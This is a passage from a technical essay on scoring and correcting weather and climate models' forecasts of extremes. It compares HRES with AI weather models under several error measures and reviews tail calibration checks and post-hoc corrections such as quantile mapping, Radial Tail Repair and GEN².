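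Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulation. The outcome is standard normal, and a third of its variance is predictable. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. An "extremist" forecaster knows it too but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5 percent of outcomes, it is 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist.

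Switching from point predictions to full distributions does not solve the problem. The perfect forecaster has a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, but on the largest outcomes the extremist again scores better, with 0.79 against 0.96. More generally, multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The best forecast is then the true probability density multiplied by the same weight and rescaled. If the weight is zero below some threshold, this forecast gives no probability to outcomes below it.

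The dilemma matters less when outcomes are highly predictable. In the same simulation, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the largest outcomes if the predictable part is large enough. Errors on observed extremes should therefore be less misleading for forecasts made one day ahead than for those made ten days ahead.

Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the problem, because calibrated forecasts of a given value are right on average. Zhang and colleagues did this as a check, keeping only the cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record. The results were qualitatively similar to those for observed records, though far fewer cases remained.

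However, requiring both models to forecast a record can still favour HRES. GraphCast forecasts few records, so requiring its agreement removes many of HRES's false alarms. When two partly independent models both forecast a record, the outcome is also likely to be higher than the more cautious forecast alone would suggest, so the cautious model's forecasts look too low in these cases even if it is calibrated. A cleaner test would take each model's forecast records separately and compare them with what happened.

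### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Biegert and colleagues used the same definition of a record but scored the models in several ways. They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, for 2022, a year that was not in any of the AI models' training data. They scored all four on the same grid against the same ECMWF analysis, using 708 starting times and lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days.

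The outcome-weighted error is the mean squared error over the cases in which a record occurred. The forecast that minimizes its expected value is the average outcome given that a record occurs, which always lies beyond the record. In the worked example with r = 0.8 and a threshold of 3, a forecaster whose honest prediction is 2 minimizes the expected error by reporting 3.25, and one whose honest prediction is 0 minimizes it by reporting 3.11.

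The threshold-weighted error, which Robert Taggart proposed in 2022, includes false alarms. Let a be the amount by which the forecast exceeds the threshold t, and b the amount by which the outcome does, with negative values for amounts below it. The score is then

- (a − b)² for a hit, when both are above the threshold,
- b² for a miss,
- a² − 2ab for a false alarm, where b is negative or zero,
- 0 when both are at or below the threshold.

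The conditional mean is an optimal forecast under this score. When the conditional mean is below the threshold, any other forecast below the threshold is equally good. The score penalizes mirror-image errors unequally. With a threshold of 30 metres per second, a forecast of 25 followed by an outcome of 35 receives a penalty of 25, but a forecast of 35 followed by an outcome of 25 receives a penalty of 75. Biegert and colleagues warn that this three-to-one ratio comes from the mathematics and does not represent anyone's actual losses. For a service that issues storm warnings, a miss may well be the more harmful error.

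The potential CRPS measures only the information in a forecast. It replaces each point forecast with a distribution estimated from the outcomes that accompanied similar forecasts, assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. It then averages the CRPS of these distributions. Stretching or shrinking a model's forecasts doesn't change the score, because only their order matters. The threshold-weighted version adds up the CRPS only over values beyond the record.

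The worked example shows how differently these measures score the same information. The author calculated the figures below. The first three forecasts are the conditional mean and its two stretched versions, and the last is a constant.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Outcome-weighted error, outcomes above 3 | Threshold-weighted error at 3, relative to the conditional mean | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
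| Conditional mean, standard deviation 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Natural spread, standard deviation 1 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| Stretched further, standard deviation 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 35 | 0.34 |
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 10.8 | 1.03 | 0.56 |

The outcome-weighted error favours the most exaggerated forecast. The threshold-weighted error doesn't reward exaggeration, but it can favour forecasts that understate extremes, so it is not a good guide to who gives useful warnings. Under this score, a forecaster who never predicts an extreme comes within 3 percent of the best possible point forecast, and does much better than one who predicts extremes exactly as often as they occur.

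The weather models' rankings changed in much the same way. Under the outcome-weighted error, HRES was generally best for all record types and lead times, as in the earlier study, and Pangu-Weather was generally worst. Under the threshold-weighted error, HRES did considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were the least informative, but they often beat both HRES and GraphCast on this measure, much as the constant forecast does well in the example. Under the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, no model was best throughout. Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium and long lead times, Aurora was best on heat at ten days, and the differences on wind shrank as the lead time grew.

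The counts behind these scores are more informative to a forecast user than the rankings. In the following table, the miss rate is the percentage of actual records that the model failed to forecast, and the false alarm ratio is the percentage of forecast records that did not occur. The frequency bias is the number of forecast records divided by the number of actual ones. The last two columns show the percentages of the threshold-weighted error due to misses and false alarms, and hits account for the rest.

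| Records | Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Error from misses | Error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 46.9 | 65.1 | 1.52 | 6.5 | 85.7 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 81.6 | 49.8 | 0.37 | 59.9 | 31.1 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 69.9 | 49.8 | 0.60 | 28.0 | 58.8 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73.2 | 29.4 | 0.38 | 58.4 | 19.3 |
| Cold | HRES | 48.7 | 45.7 | 0.95 | 18.6 | 65.1 |
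| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94.5 | 42.6 | 0.10 | 82.5 | 8.6 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 69.7 | 37.1 | 0.48 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
| Cold | Aurora | 64.7 | 22.3 | 0.45 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Wind | HRES | 62.3 | 62.1 | 0.99 | 15.4 | 77.4 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 95.8 | 76.5 | 0.18 | 68.3 | 28.2 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91.3 | 68.1 | 0.27 | 59.0 | 33.1 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90.2 | 36.0 | 0.15 | 82.2 | 5.7 |

HRES forecast almost exactly as many wind records as occurred, but it missed 62 percent of those that occurred, and a similar share of the records it forecast did not happen. Aurora missed 90 percent, but nearly two-thirds of the wind records it forecast did happen. Someone deciding whether to close a bridge might prefer either model, depending on what a closure costs.

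These figures cover land outside Antarctica, and the choice of region can matter as much as the choice of score. With oceans and Antarctica included, HRES's frequency bias for heat falls from 1.52 to 0.36, so it goes from forecasting too many heat records to far too few. Aurora then also beats HRES on heat under the outcome-weighted error at every lead time.

### Miscalibration or missing information

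To find out why the scores differ, Biegert and colleagues split the average threshold-weighted error into three parts:

error = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the error from always forecasting the average outcome. Discrimination is how much the forecasts reduce that error after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the average outcome for similar forecasts. Miscalibration is the extra error from using the forecasts without recalibration. In the worked example, with ordinary squared error, uncertainty is 1, and discrimination is 0.64 for the conditional mean and both stretched versions. Miscalibration is 0 for the conditional mean, 0.04 for the version with natural spread and about 0.20 for the version with the widest spread.

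The weather models had generally similar discrimination, with Pangu-Weather lowest, but their miscalibration differed much more. For HRES, it rose steeply with lead time and became much larger than for any AI model. Biegert and colleagues therefore attribute the differences in score mainly to miscalibration. If they are right, much of the disagreement concerns how far to stretch the forecasts, which a user can change without retraining the model.

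"Miscalibration" here, though, means only the distance from the conditional mean above the threshold. A physics-based model does not try to predict that mean, so its forecast of one realistic course of the weather counts as miscalibrated even if the simulation is perfect. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the threshold-weighted error arguably favours models trained on squared error.

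There is also reason to doubt that the models carry equal information. Biegert and colleagues recalibrated each grid cell separately, using the same data they then scored. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, ECMWF's operational analysis had an average of about 0.7 heat records, 0.4 cold records and 1.4 wind records per land cell in 2020. If 2022 was similar, each recalibration relied on very few records, which can make every model's discrimination look better than it is. Biegert and colleagues give no uncertainty for these components. Zhang and colleagues' precision and recall curves, which pool all cells, favoured HRES. But the curves come from another year, and the main comparison scores HRES against its own analysis and the AI models against ERA5. I think it is plausible, but not established, that the models carry similar information.

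### What a growing bias can prove

Zhang and colleagues regard the nearly linear growth of the bias as strong evidence that AI models fail to extrapolate beyond their training data. The worked example can test this inference because it involves no failure to extrapolate. The calculation is again the author's own.

The conditional mean averages r²y when the outcome is y, matching the formula Lerch and colleagues give for a perfect forecast. It falls short by (1 − r²)y, or 0.36y when r = 0.8. A realistic single forecast, with natural spread and the same correlation, averages ry and falls short by (1 − r)y, or 0.2y. If the old record is 3, the conditional mean falls short by 1.08 for an outcome that just reaches the record, and the realistic forecast by 0.60. For an outcome of 4, the shortfalls are 1.44 and 0.80. Both biases grow linearly with y, and the conditional mean's grows faster even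 though it is the best possible point prediction under squared error. Linear growth in bias therefore does not by itself prove that a model has failed to extrapolate.

The slope of the line is more informative. If a model could never exceed the old record, every extra degree in the outcome would add a full degree to the bias, compared with 0.36 degrees in the example. Averaging also gives the same slope below the record as above it, at least for normal distributions, whereas a cap near the record would make the line bend there. Zhang and colleagues plotted the bias only for events beyond the record, so their plot could not show a bend. Extending it to ordinary hot days would be a simple way to check for one.

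One detail of their study favours averaging as the explanation. The operational GraphCast had trained on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year and its records, yet its bias grew in the same way.

Other details are harder to explain by averaging. The two shortfalls in the example differ by a factor of 1 + r, so averaging can at most double the bias relative to a forecast with natural spread and the same correlation. Zhang and colleagues describe HRES's underestimation as far milder than that of the AI models, which suggests a larger gap. HRES may also correlate less well with the outcome than the example assumes. A random draw from the correct predictive distribution has natural spread but a correlation of only r², and falls short by the same 0.36y as the conditional mean, so if HRES behaved like such a draw, averaging would explain none of the difference in bias.

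Averaging alone also doesn't explain how the gap changes over time. For an outcome of 3, the root mean squared errors of the two forecasts differ by 0.07 when r = 0.95 and by 0.33 when r = 0.8, so the gap should at first widen as lead time increases and r falls. Zhang and colleagues found it widest at short lead times. HRES may lose information faster than the AI models, or scoring it against its own analysis may make its errors look smaller in the first days. I think both averaging and weak extrapolation probably contribute, but these data cannot separate their effects. Sun and colleagues withheld strong storms from training, and their experiment is much better evidence of failed extrapolation.

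### Checking the tail of a predictive distribution

Forecasts that give a full distribution allow a better test because they include the probability of an extreme. The threshold-weighted CRPS focuses on extremes while remaining proper. It counts only values above a threshold, but does so for every case, whether or not an extreme occurred. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018 on this measure and the extremist scores 0.575.

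Even a proper weighted score can fail to detect errors in a forecast's tail. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that, for any proper score, some forecasts with the wrong tail behaviour have expected scores arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) build on this theorem to prove that using several scores together does not avoid the problem, so the tail needs a separate check.

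The two conditions that Wessel and colleagues set for tail calibration, one on occurrence and one on severity, have a compact mathematical form. With 1 − F(t) as the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold t, the forecast distribution of values beyond t is

F_t(x) = [F(x) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)], for x ≥ t.

A forecaster is tail calibrated at t if

P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)], and

P(F_t(Y) ≤ u | Y > t) = u for every u between 0 and 1.

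Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold t approaches the highest possible outcome, but checks on real data have to use finite thresholds.

The occurrence check divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above one means the forecasts made extremes too unlikely. The severity check computes F_t(y) for each outcome y above t, using the forecast for that case. For example, with a normal forecast of mean 2 and standard deviation 0.6, a threshold of 3 and an outcome of 3.3 give F_t(y) = 0.68. A histogram of these values should be flat. A pile-up near 1 means the forecast tail is too light, and a pile-up near 0 means it is too heavy.

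The severity check uses only cases in which an extreme occurred. Selecting cases this way can reward exaggeration, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma, but the check avoids it by also restricting the forecast distribution to values above t. If the forecast is the true distribution given what the forecaster knows, outcomes above t follow F_t, and the histogram is flat. Exaggerated probabilities lower the occurrence ratio. The extremist in the simulation gives an average probability of about 0.8 to an event that happens 5 percent of the time, so the ratio is about 0.06.

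Both checks are needed. A forecaster who gives every outcome above t twice its correct probability passes the severity check but fails the occurrence check. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster who issues a realistic mix of distributions but on the wrong occasions. This forecaster passes the occurrence check because the average probability of an extreme is exactly right, but fails the severity check because, when an extreme occurs, the forecast usually puts its likely severity far too low.

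They applied the checks to one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, with 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. Two statistical corrections of ECMWF's ensemble differed only in the distribution they assumed. One used a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1 percent better, so anyone choosing by CRPS would have picked it, but its tail was much too light at 10 and 15 millimetres.

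Allen and colleagues describe the other version as tail calibrated, although the formal tests are less clear. The severity test gave p-values of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, and the occurrence test gave 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04. These tests treat all pairs as independent, but pairs from neighbouring stations on the same rainy day are not, so the true p-values are probably larger. The lowest threshold also has so many cases that even small departures from calibration are significant. The plots show the size of a fault better than the p-values do.

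A forecaster can pass both checks without any information about tomorrow's weather by issuing the long-term distribution of rainfall every day, which is perfectly calibrated, including in the tail. To detect this, Allen and colleagues group the cases by information available before the outcome, such as the general weather situation, and repeat the checks in each group. These would show that the long-term distribution makes extremes too unlikely in stormy conditions and too likely in calm ones.

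### A measuring procedure

1. Fix the thresholds and the region before looking at any forecasts, and score all models against the same observations. These should preferably come from instruments, not from an analysis that one of the models helped to produce.
2. Count hits, misses and false alarms over all cases, and report the miss rate, false alarm ratio and frequency bias together.
3. Group the cases by forecast value and compare the average outcome with the average forecast in each group. If errors on observed extremes also appear, use them to describe the shortfall and not to rank models.
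4. Compare the models' information after recalibration, for example with the threshold-weighted potential CRPS. Fit the recalibration on separate data if extremes are few.
5. For predictive distributions, report the threshold-weighted CRPS, the occurrence ratio and the severity histogram at several thresholds, and repeat the last two within groups known in advance.
6. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole storms or heatwaves, since thousands of neighbouring cells may contain only one event.

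## Correcting the outputs of a finished model

Adjusting a finished model's outputs takes fewer resources than any other way of restoring missing extremes. Retraining a weather model can take days on expensive processors, and many users have access only to its forecasts. A correction needs little more than records of past predictions and outcomes. It can make extremes appear as often as they should, but it does much less to improve the forecast of any particular extreme.

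### Stretching every prediction

Variance inflation multiplies each prediction's difference from the average by the ratio of the outcomes' standard deviation to the predictions' standard deviation. In the worked example with r = 0.8, this ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so a prediction of 2.4 becomes 3. Values above 3 then appear as often in the predictions as in the outcomes, but the squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.40, and the outcome averages only 2.4 when the inflated prediction is 3.

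Climate scientists have argued about this trade-off for decades in downscaling, which estimates local weather, such as the rain at one gauge, from the coarse output of a climate model. In *On the Use of “Inflation” in Statistical Downscaling*, von Storch (1999) raised two objections to inflation. It treats all local variability as if the large-scale weather determined it, although the same place can get very different amounts of rain under nearly identical large-scale weather. It also increases the squared error. If the coarse predictor and the local outcome both have variance 1 and their correlation is a, an ordinary regression has an expected squared error of 1 − a², and inflation adds (1 − a)². When a = 0.8, inflation raises the error from 0.36 to 0.40. When a = 0.5, it raises the error from 0.75 to 1, the same as always predicting the average. At any lower correlation, an inflated forecast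 is worse than predicting the average.

Von Storch recommended replacing inflation with random noise that has the same variance as the part of the outcome the predictor leaves unexplained. In the example, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.6. But his objection about squared error applies even more strongly to noise than to inflation. The noise is independent of the unexplained part of the outcome, so their variances add up to a mean squared error of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The case for noise has to rest on his other objection to inflation, which matters once there are predictions for more than one place. Suppose two towns share the same large-scale predictor and the unexplained parts of their outcomes are independent.

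| Prediction, r = 0.8 | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Average outcome when the prediction is 3 | Correlation between the two towns' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.80 | 0.36 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Inflated | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Conditional mean plus noise | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.92 | 0.64 |

The real outcomes in the two towns have a correlation of 0.64, and only the noisy predictions reproduce it. Simulating floods across a river basin requires that correlation, but adding a random number to a forecast of tomorrow's wind at a single harbour isn't useful.

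### Matching rank by rank

Inflation assumes that predictions fall short by the same proportion at every level. Quantile mapping drops this assumption and replaces each predicted value by the observed value of the same rank. If F_mod(x) is the share of past predictions no larger than x, and F_obs is the same function for observations, the corrected value is

T(x) = F_obs⁻¹(F_mod(x)).

Quantile mapping changes a forecast wind speed of 20 metres per second to 26 when 20 is the model's 99th percentile and 26 is the observed one. If predictions and outcomes both follow normal distributions, as in the worked example, the map is a straight line and quantile mapping is the same as inflation.

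Bailey, Nychka and colleagues (2024) describe a typical method in *Adapting Quantile Mapping to Bias Correct Solar Radiation Data*. For each location and calendar month, they pair the 1st to 99th percentiles of the modelled values with those of the observed values and interpolate between the pairs. Beyond the 99th percentile, they extend the straight line through the top two pairs. This line can exceed what is physically possible, so they correct sunlight as a fraction of what a cloudless sky would let through, then convert it back. When they tested the correction on later years than those used for the fit, errors in monthly averages ranged from −25 to 14 watts per square metre, compared with −66 to 39 before correction. This is good evidence about averages but little evidence about extremes. Each correction is based on about 3,500 daily values, of which only about 35 lie above the 99th percentile.

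Quantile mapping can reproduce the distribution of rainfall at every location and still get the regional average wrong on individual days. In *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, Maraun (2013) took one 25-kilometre grid box of a regional climate model, over the Harz Mountains in Germany, and mapped its daily rainfall for 1961 to 2000 onto each of 20 rain gauges inside the box. By construction, the corrected rainfall at each gauge had exactly the observed distribution. Averaged over the 20 gauges, though, the heaviest days were about 30 percent too wet, and there were too many days without rain. At a given gauge, the same simulated value always becomes the same corrected value, so a heavy day in the model becomes a heavy day at all 20 gauges, whereas real downpours are local. The hilltop gauge at Stiege is wetter on average than the valley gauge at Thale, but on some real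 days the valley gets more rain, which never happens in the corrected data.

Extending the two-town example to 20 towns gives an error of about this size. The average outcome has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36/20 = 0.658 and a standard deviation of 0.81. The inflated predictions rise and fall together, so their average keeps a standard deviation of 1, and its extremes are 23 percent too high. It exceeds the level that the real average exceeds with probability 0.00135 five or six times as often. An insurer can use inflated predictions to get the right frequency of storms at one site, but will overestimate the worst years when adding up losses over a region.

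Maraun does not object to quantile mapping when the observations are as coarse as the model, because the mapping then doesn't have to add local variability that the model lacks. He also expects fewer problems with temperature, which varies more smoothly from place to place than rain does.

Correction can also distort trends. At Thale, the largest winter downpours in the simulation came early in the record. The map raised them by about 80 percent and the smaller, later ones by about 30 percent, which made the downward trend, relative to typical values, 86 percent steeper. Switanek (2017), in *Scaled distribution mapping*, attributes such distortions of projected climate change to the assumption that a correction fitted in one period holds in every other. A forecasting service makes the same assumption if it keeps the old map after replacing its model.

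### The dispute over single-value forecasts

Gerd Bürger defended inflation in a comment on Maraun's article, and Maraun (2014) answered in *Reply to “Comment on ‘Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling’”* with a simulation of 100,000 cases. He turned each forecast into a yes or no on whether the outcome would pass its 95th percentile, and compared these with forecasts that gave the correct probability. He scored both sets with the Brier skill score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. The score is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who always says "5 percent".

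| Correlation between predictor and outcome | Ordinary regression | Inflated regression | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Maraun concluded that inflation is "appropriate for neither prediction nor simulation". Glahn (2016), in *Comment on “Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling”*, disagreed about prediction. He agreed that probabilities would be an excellent choice if users accepted them, but said that many users insist on one number. For those users, he considered inflation a workable way to forecast rare events, though he did not claim it was the best. Glahn knew that inflation increases the error, since he co-wrote the 1966 note that Maraun cites to show this.

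The disagreement is partly about how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. When a forecast is a plain yes or no, the Brier score penalises the two equally. For every 100 outcomes above 3 in the worked example, the original predictions catch 4 and raise 2 or 3 false alarms, while the inflated predictions catch 28 and raise 72. Each additional hit therefore comes with about three additional false alarms, so inflation is worthwhile for anyone to whom a miss is more than three times as harmful as a false alarm. Glahn has a point, because many people who issue storm warnings are in that position.

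But they could have had the same warnings without inflation by acting on original forecasts above 2.4 instead of 3. Inflation only lets them keep the more familiar threshold. It also fixes the probability at which they act, because an original forecast of 2.4 means a 16 percent chance of exceeding 3. A user who needs to act at a 5 percent chance, or at 40 percent, needs a different threshold, which can't be determined from the variance of the outcomes.

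People who issue probabilities can still inflate their forecasts by accident. Forecasting centres usually judge an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts for the same day, by whether the spread of its members matches the error of their average. Suppose someone centres a large ensemble on the inflated forecast, whose squared error is 0.40, and gives the members a variance of 0.40 around it. The ensemble passes this check perfectly, but each member now has a total variance of 1.40 instead of 1, and members exceed 3 about four times too often. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, prove that an ensemble can pass the spread check in this way and warn that tuning an ensemble to pass can make its forecasts worse. They recommend checking separately whether members and outcomes have the same long-run mean, whether they have the same long-run variance,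 and whether members correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the outcomes.

### Extending the map past the observations

A quantile map built purely from ranks has nothing to say about a prediction larger than any in the record. The usual way to continue it is to fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses over a high threshold, once for the model and once for the observations. Let u_M and u_O be the levels that modelled and observed values exceed equally often, say on 1 percent of days, and let β and ξ be the fitted scales and shapes. Setting the two exceedance probabilities equal gives

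T(x) = u_O + (β_O/ξ_O) · [(1 + ξ_M(x − u_M)/β_M)^(ξ_O/ξ_M) − 1].

If both tails have the same shape, this becomes a straight line with slope β_O/β_M. The straight-line extension that Bailey and colleagues use is therefore correct when the model's tail has the right shape and only its scale is wrong.

For example, daily rainfall might have u_M = 40 millimetres, β_M = 8 and ξ_M = 0.1 in the model, and u_O = 50, β_O = 12 and ξ_O = 0.2 at the gauge. For a simulated day of 80 millimetres, the term inside the brackets is 1 + 0.1 × 40/8 = 1.5. Raising it to the power 0.2/0.1 = 2 gives 2.25, so the corrected value is 50 + 60 × 1.25 = 125 millimetres. A straight line with slope 1.5 would have given 110. Days with at least 80 millimetres in the model are as rare as days with at least 125 at the gauge, and each occurs about one day in 5,800, or once in 16 years.

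The formula is less precise than it looks because the shape parameter, ξ_O, is hard to estimate. Forty years of daily data contain about 146 days above the 1 percent level, which gives ξ_O a standard error of about 0.1. With the other parameters held fixed, the correction would change 80 millimetres to 110 if ξ_O were 0.1 and to 145 if it were 0.3. Anyone designing a drain from the corrected value should also consider that range.

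### Radial Tail Repair

Fitting a separate tail at every location brings back Maraun's problem, because the separate maps don't control how extremes at different locations occur together. In *Radial Tail Repair*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) propose a single correction for all locations at once. They designed it for diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn random noise into realistic samples, such as an hour of rainfall at 150 cities. The correction adjusts the trained model's samples without changing the model itself.

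Their method treats each sample as an arrow in a space with one axis per city. The arrow's length, or radius, measures how extreme the hour is overall, and its direction shows how the rain divides among the cities. For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, the radius becomes independent of the direction and follows a power law far from the origin. One can therefore lengthen the arrows in that region without changing the pattern of rain.

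The first task is to find where "far enough" begins. Cherkaoui and colleagues try 30 thresholds, from one that 30 percent of the samples exceed to one that about 6 percent exceed. At each threshold, they test whether radius and direction are independent by shuffling the directions among the samples and checking whether dependence is stronger in the true pairing than in the shuffled ones. They average the p-value over 20 repetitions and look for the threshold where the average crosses 0.4, since it would be about 0.5 if radius and direction were truly independent. They do this for both the real data and the generated samples, then use the higher of the two thresholds, u, for both.

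Next they estimate the tail index α with the Hill estimator, which uses the N samples whose radius R exceeds u:

α = 1 / [average of log(R/u) over those N samples].

If the average logarithm is 0.5, for example, the index is 2. Together with π, the share of samples beyond u, this gives the probability of exceeding any larger radius r as π(r/u)^(−α). Writing P for the real data and Q for the generated samples, the radius that is as rare in the real data as r is among the generated samples is

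T(r) = u · (π_P/π_Q)^(1/α_P) · (r/u)^(α_Q/α_P).

Suppose u = 10, a tenth of the real and a tenth of the generated samples lie beyond u, and the index is 2 for the real data but 4 for the model, whose tail is too light. Then T(r) = 10(r/10)². A generated hour with 12 millimetres in one city and 16 in another has a radius of 20, which one generated sample in 160 exceeds. The map changes the radius to 40, which one real sample in 160 exceeds, and the rainfall becomes 24 and 32 millimetres, still in the ratio 3 to 4.

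Two safeguards limit the correction. It phases in between u and 1.25u, so a radius of 11 moves to about 11.4 instead of the full 12.1. It also only lengthens arrows, so it can't fix a model that makes extremes too strong.

Cherkaoui and colleagues also prove that the estimated map approaches the ideal one as data accumulate. Let m_P and m_Q be the expected numbers of real and generated samples beyond u. For all radii between u and r, the error in the logarithm of the corrected radius is at most of the order of

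(m_P^(−1/2) + m_Q^(−1/2) + u^(−ρ)) · (1 + log r) + u^(−ρ*),

where ρ and ρ* are larger the faster the two tails settle into exact power laws. The terms in m shrink when a lower threshold lets in more samples, and the terms in u shrink when the threshold is higher, so there is a best threshold in between. The factor log r is the cost of extrapolating. In the example, 300 real samples beyond u would give the index of 2 a standard error of about 0.12. An estimate that is too low by that much would send a radius of 20 to 43.5 instead of 40, an error of 9 percent. A radius of 100 would go to about 1,320 instead of 1,000, an error of 32 percent.

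The theorem assumes a threshold fixed in advance or chosen on separate data, but in practice the method picks one from the samples it then fits. The theorem also assumes that the generated tail is a power law. Cherkaoui and colleagues mention a known result that a generator cannot turn Gaussian noise into a power-law tail if there is a limit to how much it can stretch distances. Many standard diffusion models may well fall under that result, which makes the guarantee least certain for the models that most need correction. Their true tail would then be lighter than the fitted one, so the fit would overstate how often they produce very large radii, and the correction would be too small far out in the tail.

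Cherkaoui and colleagues tested the method on hourly rainfall at 150 cities in the eastern United States and 150 in the western. For each region, they trained the generators on 25,000 samples, fitted the correction with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples, and evaluated it on about 65,000 held-out samples. The original models produced too few extremes in both regions. The correction removed much of the shortfall at single cities, in the radius and at the wettest city of each hour. A general measure of the distance between real and generated samples hardly changed, as one would hope for a method that leaves ordinary hours alone.

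The rainfall test covered events with a probability as low as 1 in 1,000, which occur for about nine hours a year in each city. The 5,000 fitting samples contain about five such hours per city, so the method extrapolates from little data, though not to rainfall that most people would call a disaster. Cherkaoui and colleagues split the data at random, so hours from one storm may be in both the fitting and the test samples, which would make the result look better than it should. They also ran each experiment only once. On artificial data with a known tail index of 1.7, where they could draw 5 million test samples, the improvement held down to probabilities of 1 in 100,000.

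The method worked less well on wildfires. The US record for 1992 to 2024 gives only each fire's final size, so there is no direction to preserve and the method reduces to a one-dimensional tail map. With the same amounts of training and fitting data, and a million fires for evaluation, the corrected model produced too many of the very largest fires. Cherkaoui and colleagues attribute this to the power law, which fits the sizes only approximately. It sets no upper limit on size, even though large fires eventually run out of things to burn.

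The map changes only lengths, so it doesn't correct errors in the directions. If real extreme hours soak a whole stretch of coast but the model's extreme hours drench one inland city, the corrected model will still drench that city, as rarely and as severely as a real storm hits the coast. Measures that count exceedances would not reveal this error. In the same experiments, Cherkaoui and colleagues also tested a heavy-tailed generator of a kind that has to be trained from scratch. When they set its whole network to zero, it produced far-tail extremes at nearly the same frequency. Its extremes came from the noise, and it had learned almost nothing about where they occur.

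### A learned second stage

A neural network can correct spatial patterns as well as the size of values if it takes the whole map as input. *GEN²* (Wang, Barthel Sorensen and Sapsis, 2025) uses one to correct a fast climate emulator, a statistical model that turns a given course of global temperature into plausible daily weather. The emulator combines 500 fixed weather patterns whose strengths vary over time as correlated normal variables. These patterns account for about 80 percent of the variance in wind, temperature and humidity near the ground. Much of the extreme weather comes from the remaining 20 percent and from departures from the normal distribution.

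Training the correction is awkward because the emulator's weather on a given date has nothing to do with the real weather on that date. A network trained to turn one into the other with the least squared error would learn to ignore its input and return the seasonal average, which is the smoothing problem in its purest form. Wang and colleagues avoid this by nudging. While generating the training data, they keep pulling the emulator towards the real weather on a time scale of six hours:

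dν/dt = dη̂/dt − (ν − η)/τ.

Here η̂ is the free-running emulator, η the real weather, ν the nudged version and τ the six hours. The nudged emulator follows the real weather's slow changes but keeps its own faulty fast variations, so each of its maps can be paired with a real one. Nudging also damps the emulator a little, which Wang and colleagues correct by rescaling the nudged maps to the emulator's usual mean and variance. A diffusion model then learns the distribution of real maps that can accompany a given nudged map. Once trained, it takes maps from the free-running emulator and samples a corrected version of each.

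They compared the result's statistics with ERA5 for 1979 to 2018. The table gives global root-mean-square errors before and after the learned correction. Errors in the 97.5 percent quantile are in each variable's own units. Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from rare, large departures.

| Variable | Error in 97.5% quantile, before | After | Change | Error in kurtosis, before | After | Change |
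|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west wind | 1.14 | 0.46 | −60% | 0.84 | 0.57 | −33% |
| North–south wind | 0.99 | 0.33 | −66% | 0.68 | 0.46 | −33% |
| Temperature | 0.67 | 0.35 | −48% | 0.89 | 0.68 | −24% |
| Humidity | 0.46 | 0.17 | −63% | 1.78 | 1.38 | −23% |

The correction reduces the quantile errors by roughly half or more. But the 97.5 percent quantile is a mild extreme, which each place exceeds for a total of about nine days a year. The smaller gains in kurtosis suggest that the correction works less well further into the tail. The test years were also used for training.

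A second experiment is a fairer test of new conditions. Wang and colleagues trained the system on one simulation of a high-emissions future from a conventional climate model, then compared its output with ten simulations of each of four emissions scenarios. The error in the 97.5th percentile of temperature stayed below half a degree in every scenario, including the three not used in training. These errors are measured against another model, so the experiment shows that the correction carries over between scenarios, but not that either model predicts the real extremes of 2090 correctly.

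The system simulates about 720 years a day, compared with about 40 for a conventional climate model, so it suits estimating rare risks that require thousands of years of simulated weather. It does not forecast particular days. Because it corrects each map separately, it does not fix errors in timing, so a heatwave that ends too soon in the emulator still ends too soon in the corrected output.

### What an order-preserving map cannot do

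Inflation and quantile mapping preserve the order of the predictions. If the model predicted more wind for Tuesday than for Wednesday, so does the corrected forecast, and equal predictions stay equal. Radial Tail Repair does the same for the radius. For any increasing map T, the days on which T(X) exceeds 30 are exactly the days on which X exceeds some lower number. The corrected forecasts therefore allow the same trade-offs between hits and false alarms as the original ones, and the precision-recall curve is unchanged.

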